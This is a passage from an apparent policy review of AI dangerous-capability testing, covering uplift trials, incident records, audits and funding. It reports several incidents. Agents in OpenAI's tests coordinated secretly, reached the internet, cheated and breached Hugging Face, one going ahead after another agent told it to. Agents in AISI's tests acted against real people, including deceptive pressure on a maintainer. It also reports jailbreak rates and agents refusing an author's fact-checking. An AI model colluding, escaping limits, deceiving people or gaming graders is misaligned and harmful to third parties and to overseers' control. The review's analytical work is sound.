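| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | not reported |

Long-Form Virology was the exception. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the scientific paper on which the task was based, and AI gave them no measurable advantage once they had it.

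The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. It randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the coding and agentic tasks, to groups. The other ten answered the written question sets, including the virology test, and alternated between working with AI and without it. With only ten people, those results may depend a lot on who they were. Even so, a rise from 5% to 28% is hard to attribute to a few unusual participants, since each of the ten worked under both conditions.

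On most task sets, the best model working alone did better than novices using models. People sometimes ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

### Why both results can be right

The two trials used many of the same models, so differences in model quality can't explain much of the gap. The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. Participants in the computer study had finished the task once a model gave them a correct answer, while those in the laboratory still had weeks of practical work to do.

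The laboratory participants could also make as many attempts as they liked, which gave the internet group time to catch up on planning. Hong and colleagues found that the groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although the AI group made its first requests sooner.

Even if AI makes planning much easier, a laboratory trial may not detect the effect. Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of making a sound plan from 20% to 60%, and that one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. AI then triples the overall success rate, from 2% to 6%, but in groups of 77 that means about five successes instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

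This can't fully reconcile the results. The improvement in the computer study was about 3.5 times, which is above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval (2.62), so models from mid-2025 probably helped less with the full workflow than with biology questions. The test scores were a good guide to how much models could help people answer similar questions, but a poor guide to how many people would finish the experiment.

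British government tests fit the same pattern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that instructions written by models have worked in a laboratory. Success in a laboratory is stronger evidence than a high mark from a grader, but it doesn't show how many novices could follow the instructions.

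### Why trials may overstate or understate real help

A trial can make novices look more capable than they would be outside it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. Participants also didn't have to avoid the police. These conditions raised the success rates of the groups with and without AI, but it is less clear whether they widened the difference between them. Participants also know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

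Trials that switch off a model's safeguards might exaggerate the help that ordinary users get. But Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards on the models they used.

Other features of trials push the estimate down. Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training in using AI and weren't allowed to study the tasks between sessions. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that people may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A real attacker might also be far more determined than a paid undergraduate. Trials also report averages, and an average over 77 people is a poor guide to what the ablest one in a thousand could do.

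Most trials also study novices, although experts are the more relevant group for some of the most serious dangers. Trained biologists already have much of the manual skill that the novices lacked, and can spot bad advice. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and students gained 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even their best plans weren't fully workable. A laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to run, partly because success at novel research is difficult to define.

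### Cost and delay

The METR post puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, between the costs of two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Once built, though, a benchmark can test another model for very little. The post argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

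Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The post therefore suggests running trials about twice a year, alongside the usual tests for each release, and using them to check what the benchmark scores mean. It says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But dividing the same people among more models would leave fewer in each comparison, and the Active Site trial already had too few.

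### The few trials in hacking

Few comparable trials exist in hacking. The main one, by RAND for AISI, is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, and AI made no statistically significant difference to most of the completion rates. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

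On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most with the first questions, so it may have been better at helping them start than at helping them finish. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the AI users got at least one, so this trial is a poor guide to what they could have done with an unrestricted model.

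The result was out of date before RAND published it. In April 2026, its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts and did little except restart stuck processes. They infer that anyone who can install the tool could now do the same, which seems likely, although they didn't test it with novices. In biology, a better model can't take over the physical work so easily, so a null result there may not go out of date as fast.

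Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours. People with AI found more real weaknesses and got further into the network, although the highest individual score went to someone without it.

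The same AI working alone failed to get into any of the internal machines. This is the reverse of most of the biology question sets, where people using the model did worse than the model alone, and it suggests that testing a model alone can also understate what a person could do with it. But this was only one run with one model. People with AI also strayed much more often into systems they had no permission to attack, which is a serious fault in a professional tester but wouldn't matter to a criminal.

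## Evidence from real attacks and from tests that went wrong

Records of real attacks offer another check on test results, because attackers choose their own targets, tools and models, while volunteers in a trial work on tasks that researchers choose. The records of hacking attacks changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

### The rise in AI-assisted hacking

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Either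 the officials had a different kind of attack in mind, or the records lag behind events by several weeks.

In the earlier article, Martin also reported a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in incidents within months because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. By late November the NCSC was naming the attack software behind the incidents. Artex was getting the most attention, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it, according to Martin.

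The agency's finding is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have become more frequent, but not that they have become more novel. The NCSC said that attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

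Severity is harder to judge, because a marked rise in attacks could consist mostly of minor ones. At least one victim was prominent, as Artex was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

These records fit the test results fairly well. AISI had concluded from its simulations that the best models could attack small, weakly defended networks, whose owners are the most likely to have neglected standard practice. The NCSC also found the new attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, which matches Irregular's tests, as these suggested that models were getting better at breaking in but not at hiding. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes.

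In tests, leading models have found previously unknown flaws, while the attacks the NCSC described used only known ones, though an attacker who can get in through an old flaw has little reason to look for a new one. The agency has become more alarmed about what models can do, and in December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

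### Why attack counts can't check a model's score

The number of successful attacks depends on how many attempts people make as well as how often an attempt works. If cheaper tools let attackers make ten times as many attempts, each half as likely to succeed, successful attacks would rise fivefold even though the tools had become worse. A rise in successful attacks could therefore come from better models, cheaper models or more attackers.

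Attackers also don't necessarily use the models that score highest. The NCSC linked the rise to attack software that people combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Open models trail the leading closed ones by several months, so attacks in October may better reflect what leading models could do in spring. With resold access, though, the attacker may be using a current leading model through an account in somebody else's name.

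A very capable model with strong filters might appear in far fewer attacks than a mediocre model without them, so ranking models by how often they appear in attacks could reverse their order of capability.

Victims can rarely tell which model attacked them. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered a break-in last July, it could see that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and reported the attack to the police, but it didn't know whose agent it was. It found out only because OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and a criminal wouldn't have done so.

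Outside investigators have less evidence to examine. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

The records are also biased towards attacks that somebody noticed. This makes the NCSC's observation that AI-driven attacks are noisy less reassuring, because the agency is less likely to hear about quiet ones. Companies may hide embarrassing incidents, or publicise them to make their models look powerful. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt when developers reported that models had attacked outsiders during tests. That suspicion is hard to sustain for the Hugging Face breach, because the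 victim reported the attack before OpenAI said anything.

### Why the lack of biological attacks is weak evidence

There is no confirmed public case of a biological attack that depended on help from AI. This is some evidence that few people both want to and are able to carry out such an attack, but it is very weak evidence about what models can do.

When few groups attempt an attack, a year without a successful one is weak evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Suppose that five groups try each year, and that AI raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The chance of a year without a successful attack falls only from 95% to 77%, so such a year is likely in both cases. With 5,000 attempts a year, as there might be in hacking, the same improvement would raise the expected number of successes from 50 to 250, and people would soon notice.

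Biological projects are also slow, and the people behind them have strong reasons to keep them secret. If somebody began one with a model released this year, the result might not be visible for a long time. Safeguards may have stopped other projects. The absence of an attack, like a model's failure on a test, doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. The rise in hacking isn't evidence of a similar rise in biology either, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, it isn't clear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

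### The Hugging Face breach

Like a medical case report about a single patient, an incident during testing can show that something is possible but not how common it is. Unlike most records of crime, records of these incidents include the names of the models, the settings and detailed logs.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials, but that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later established that its own models had carried out the intrusion while being tested on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

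OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp its significance, and hacking tests resumed once they had repaired the system. Within days the agents were in contact again and were searching other companies' systems for answers to the test.

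Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right flag by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved these agents' scores.

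The breach is stronger evidence than a benchmark score that the models can hack real systems. They found unknown flaws in a working company's systems without seeing the source code, while the company had security staff on duty. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said this implied that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations apply in the real world. That is fair as a statement about what is possible, but one breach can't establish how often such an attack would succeed, or whether a model's score in a simulation predicts how often it would. Hugging Face also caught and stopped the intruders, a possibility that AISI's undefended test networks don't include.

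ExploitGym scores each agent on its own task, so it doesn't measure what agents can do together. In the breach, the agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and pooled their computing power. OpenAI believes this let them do much more than any one of them could have done alone. Some agents refused to join in because the work was plainly unauthorised. One hesitated for that reason but continued after another agent told it to go ahead.

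The test does not show that ChatGPT is likely to do the same, because OpenAI had switched off its public filters. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

### The AISI incident

AISI found a similar problem in its own laboratory later that month. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

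In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

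Sol's two actions came from a single run, so nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, went out of bounds. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, though other agents went beyond theirs even with correct instructions.

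AISI had given these agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also not told them to leave real people alone. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of hacking ability than the Hugging Face breach, particularly as the main attack failed. It is much better evidence of what models will try without being asked.

One possible excuse is that the model thought everything was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test with simulated targets and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but for unsound reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. Evaluators already worry that a model might behave better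 because it recognises a test, but these results suggest that a model could also be more dangerous because it wrongly believes it is in one.

### What realism adds and what it costs

Evaluators found by accident that separate agents could work together to attack another company, and that a model had tried to deceive a real person. People who had never agreed to take part bore the consequences. ExploitGym's score would not have revealed the joint attack, and a test range with no route to real people would not have shown the attempted deception.

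Once researchers know what to look for, they can study some of this behaviour more safely in simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret, because a model that says the targets are simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating an attack as important evidence of a problem.

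Some precautions, such as monitoring, wouldn't make tests less realistic. A system that only alerts people doesn't change what a model can do until somebody intervenes, so it need not lower the model's score. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but that monitoring wasn't running on those tests. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test in progress.

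Restricting internet access makes tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. Removing impossible tasks is also difficult, because in tests on real products nobody knows in advance which tasks are impossible.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as the first phase of the work. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, a stricter standard than trusting the model to stay within its task.

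Developers lost time as well. OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude got into the systems of three organisations. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) suggests that these might easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). As a side effect, this temporarily reduced independent scrutiny of the models that had just caused concern.

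Realistic tests are also expensive. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of the testing company EquiStamp says that a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, the flaws for a benchmark the size of CVE-Bench, which has 40, would cost $2–4 million. One AI company responded that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but shift the risk to the software's owners.

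The same article reports that some outside testers now get days rather than weeks with a new model, which leaves little time to build a secure environment around it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a model can do harm during training or internal tests.

The precautions at AISI and OpenAI did not protect people from tests run elsewhere. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events, none of which exposed private data.

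## What audits of published tests find covered and missing

The incidents exposed problems that no single test score would have revealed. Audits can expose others by comparing many tests or developers to find dangers that nobody is testing for. But most auditors see only what developers choose to publish, so a danger that seems untested may have been tested but not reported.

### Eight developers in June 2025

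Ho and Berg compared what eight notable AI developers had published about biological risk. They counted a model release as tested if the developer reported biological tests and gave at least a line or two about the methods and results. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had never published anything about whether they ran such tests.

Those four companies may have tested in private. The finding also dates from June 2025, 18 months ago, and a company can change its practice with a single release, so it isn't evidence of what they publish now.

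The other four differed a lot. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, in a much shorter section than those for its previous models. Ho and Berg considered the reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 even less comprehensive. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality, but a developer that relies mostly on question sets will learn little once models score near the maximum on them.

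Outsiders also rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's test, except on saturated public benchmarks. For example, o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody could say how much it would have helped people in Anthropic's trial on acquiring bioweapons. A dangerous model could therefore attract less attention just because its developer tested it less. Some outside groups had compared models. AISI tested five in May 2024, and RAND's analyses together covered more than 30, but such studies were infrequent and some didn't name the models.

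Ho and Berg pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too lightly or report too little, because a worrying result can lead to extra safeguards and delays. They suggested trusting outside testers more. Since then, SecureBio has published results for named OpenAI models, and CAISI has done so for GLM-5.2. This makes comparison easier than it was in 2025, at least for companies that cooperate with testers or release their models' weights.

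### Twelve safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's public policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%:

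| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurable results would show that it has reached that limit. It connects test scores to decisions, yet even the best practices in risk analysis score only 39%. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy in risk analysis.

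Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so outsiders can't tell whether a test result exceeds the company's limit. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. They concentrate on fixed categories, such as weapons and hacking, so improving their existing tests wouldn't solve this problem. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear explanation.

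These grades need some caution because one of the graders, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the paper behind the criteria, so the group was partly marking companies against its own ideal. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involved judgment. They checked whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment was any good or whether the company kept it, so a company with a vague framework could still have excellent tests, or the reverse.

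### Reviews of the research

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest review. More than 100 AI experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The experts describe an "evaluation gap": a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Their agreement adds weight to this conclusion, but they were summarising existing research and added no new measurements.

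*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far biological benchmark scores are from an estimate of real-world risk. The review grew out of Turner's notes on hundreds of papers, benchmarks, trials and policy proposals over the previous year, not a systematic search with fixed rules about what to include.

Turner asked a group of AI agents to check every fact and statistic in a draft of the paper, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject. He eventually checked the paper by hand. Safeguards against misuse can therefore also slow down the people who audit the tests.

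### Coverage by danger

A newer kind of source is a public record that an outside group keeps on many models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes 78 model reports and results from 17 of its own benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives results for each model by name, which removes much of the comparison problem that Ho and Berg described. Coverage is still uneven, with 54 models in each of the chemical and biological benchmarks and 20 in the one for cheating on ordinary tasks.

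The chemical and biological entries measure safeguards, not dangerous capability. Gray Swan tries to trick each model into helping with a weapon and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, a user who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

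The table below combines these audits with the tests, trials and incidents described earlier. "Outside validation" means a check against something other than another automated test, such as a trial with people or a real attack. A dash means that none of the sources described here gives an answer, not that nothing exists.

| Danger | Public automated tests | Saturation | Outside validation | Independent testing | Main gap |
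|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | WMDP, LAB-Bench, Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench | Most older question sets; not the Virology Capabilities Test | Trials with novices in a laboratory and at a computer | SecureBio and AISI | Physical skill, and help for experts doing new work |
| Chemical | WMDP's 408 questions | Largely saturated | A trial of written plans | Gray Swan, for safeguards only | No hard practical test with specialists' scores for comparison |
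| Nuclear and radiological | — | — | The same trial of written plans | — | Very little public evidence of any kind |
| Hacking | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyberGym and others | Most older tests and some new ones | Trials with people; real breaches | AISI, CAISI and Irregular | Defenders who detect and respond to the attack |
| Large-scale manipulation | — | — | — | Gray Swan lists it as a risk area | — |
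| Autonomous AI research | NanoGPT Speedrun | Anthropic's best task-based tests | Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | METR | Much of the best evidence is confidential |

Hacking has the best coverage. The nuclear and radiological entry comes from Amazon and Nemesys Insights' study of written plans. One trial involving one company is very little evidence of whether models add to this danger. Gray Swan has no nuclear area among its four catastrophic risk areas, which are chemical weapons, biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

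METR has used a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model quickly. The tests for autonomous AI research are losing their value quickly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on Anthropic's document of the same name, reports that the company's best task-based tests have saturated and that the company is less sure than before that the risk is low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

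### Meta's account of its own gaps

Developers sometimes identify the gaps themselves. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of Meta's fairly small open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared the model with three other open models and concluded that it was unlikely to add to existing dangers.

On Cybench, the model solved 10 of the 40 puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. A second test used ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists. Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present, gave them the intermediate steps and supplied the result of any step they failed. None of the four models fully broke into any machine.

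Meta then explained why these results might be too reassuring. Its tests left out important areas, including long attacks and cloud systems. The models had only two basic tools and might have shown more ability with better ones. The tests also lacked a realistic company network with security software and staff responding to the attack. Meta said its biological tests covered only two broad kinds of ability, knowledge and experimental design.

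This is much more useful to an outsider than a bare statement that the model is safe, because it shows which parts of the conclusion are weak. Some of the weaknesses also matter less for Meta's comparison of the models. If basic tools reduced all four models' scores about equally, their ranking may still be right even though every score is too low.

But a model that is no worse than its rivals can still be dangerous if they are dangerous too. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. By the time Meta's report came out in May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench puzzle it tried, yet Meta took the low Cybench scores as a sign of the limits of leading models.

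### Models that users can change and models that don't chat

Meta did not test what would happen if somebody retrained the model to remove its safety training or make it better at causing harm. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because one expert could retrain it and share the result with everyone else. Meta acknowledged that other open projects had explored this kind of test and said it intended to do so in future.

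The problem affects every row of the table. The developer of a closed model can at least control which version people use. A test of an open model covers only the released version, and anyone can later make untested versions. A test that includes harmful retraining would give a better idea of what the model could become, although an attacker might still find a more effective method than the evaluators did.

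Specialised biology models are another gap. Ho and Berg looked mainly at language models, but noted that biological design tools such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 might matter more for the worst harms. They reasoned that language models mostly spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools could help someone create a more dangerous pathogen.

Tests of language models don't transfer easily to specialised biological tools. A model that takes in protein or DNA sequences and produces more of them can't answer a virologist's question about a failed experiment, so the Virology Capabilities Test would give no useful score. The genomic model that Chan and colleagues describe had this problem and a second one, because outsiders could retrain it.

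### Outside testers' time and access

Independent testers usually depend on AI companies for access to the models they test. Axios reported in July that testers get days instead of weeks with a new model, and that they often share a single connection with others and quickly reach its usage limit. This can affect the results, since a small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is.

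Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and limited access. Testers who expect to need access to a company's next model have a reason to avoid harsh criticism of the current one, even if the company doesn't pay them.

METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much the terms can vary:

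| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of access to the model, plus information from Anthropic | Could review and edit it |
| Review on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Extensive private data | Could redact private information |

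For the September summary, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. It was not paid for the work, which avoids one conflict of interest, but it could not have independently confirmed 212 scores in the ten days it had.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer didn't intend. It did not assess whether people could misuse the model to make weapons or attack computers. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's changes in response to Anthropic's comments did not alter any conclusion.

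METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, and it relies on the kind of test that is now saturating. The quality of dangerous-capability tests therefore matters more, even though METR's review wasn't about misuse.

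In its second review of the same document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither review covered the report's chemical and biological section, where Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its filters that it hadn't noticed for eleven months. A capability test couldn't have detected that gap, because it was in the safeguards and not the model.

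Access has since improved at one company. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff almost the same internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Google, Meta and OpenAI have cooperated more narrowly, joining Anthropic in a month-long pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That pilot, too, was about misaligned agents inside the companies, not misuse by outsiders.

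### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily give everyone else better information. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

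Small differences between private and public versions can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was accelerating its research. Publicly, Anthropic said the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't show readers how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

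Test developers have good reason to keep some material secret, such as marking schemes for weapons plans and unpublished software flaws, which attackers can use until somebody fixes them. Private questions also stay out of training data, which is why Gray Swan doesn't publish its own. But secrecy means outsiders can't check whether the questions are good, whether the marking is fair or whether a high score came from a shortcut.

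That argument doesn't justify all the secrecy. Ho and Berg found that developers often left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores, how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities, and who did the red-teaming. None of these would help anyone make a weapon, and without them a reader can't tell whether a low score is reassuring.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could reach their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, since readers who see only a verdict may be unable to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction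 is unavoidable, and says that when she helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, the investigators did not publish their prompts or code.

Her argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, where the evidence mostly concerns how models behave and how companies monitor them. It applies less fully to biology, where the evidence may be dangerous. Even there, a developer could show the sensitive material to a few independent specialists and publish the sample size, the comparison group, the scoring range and the testing conditions. The public would then have to trust the specialists only about the questions.

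## Whether public money should pay for the missing tests

Publishing more about existing tests would help people judge them, but somebody would still have to pay for the missing ones, such as a hard practical test in chemistry or a hacking test with defenders who respond to the attack. Governments, foundations and developers already pay for some of this work.

### Why the market may not supply them

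Once a test exists, any number of developers and governments can use it, and running it on another model is usually cheap. Whoever builds it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. If a test cost $2 million and were worth $600,000 to each of five developers, it would be worth $3 million to them together, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone, and each would have a reason to wait for another to do so.

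Developers could solve that problem by arranging to share the cost through an existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They have much less reason to pay for the benefit that goes to everybody else. A bank that uses a chatbot will pay to find out whether it leaks account details, because the bank would bear the loss, but it gains almost nothing by paying to find out whether the model could help someone start an epidemic. The policy writer Anton Leicht similarly argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that ordinary demand supports commercial testing for a narrow range of problems, but tests of more distant and severe dangers need grants or state contracts.

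Developers also have an interest in favourable results. In their memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add that outside testers who need repeat business from developers have a similar conflict of interest. How much these conflicts matter depends partly on how severe the danger is and whether anyone else can check the test.

Some tests also need classified knowledge. Private companies find it difficult to use classified material on a large scale, and they cannot access the most sensitive material at all. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this problem, because much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, including tests of how well a model helps with laboratory troubleshooting.

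These arguments don't all support the same policy. The need for classified knowledge is a reason for a government to build a test itself. Conflicts of interest are a reason to keep the developer from controlling the test, but either a foundation or a government could do that. The main argument for using taxpayers' money is that the benefits are shared and nobody else will pay for the test. That argument depends heavily on publishing the results, because if a government keeps them secret, its officials can act on them but other developers and outside researchers learn nothing.

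### What the tests cost

Building a test is cheap compared with most government programmes, but expensive compared with what America's testing centre has to spend:

| Item | Approximate cost |
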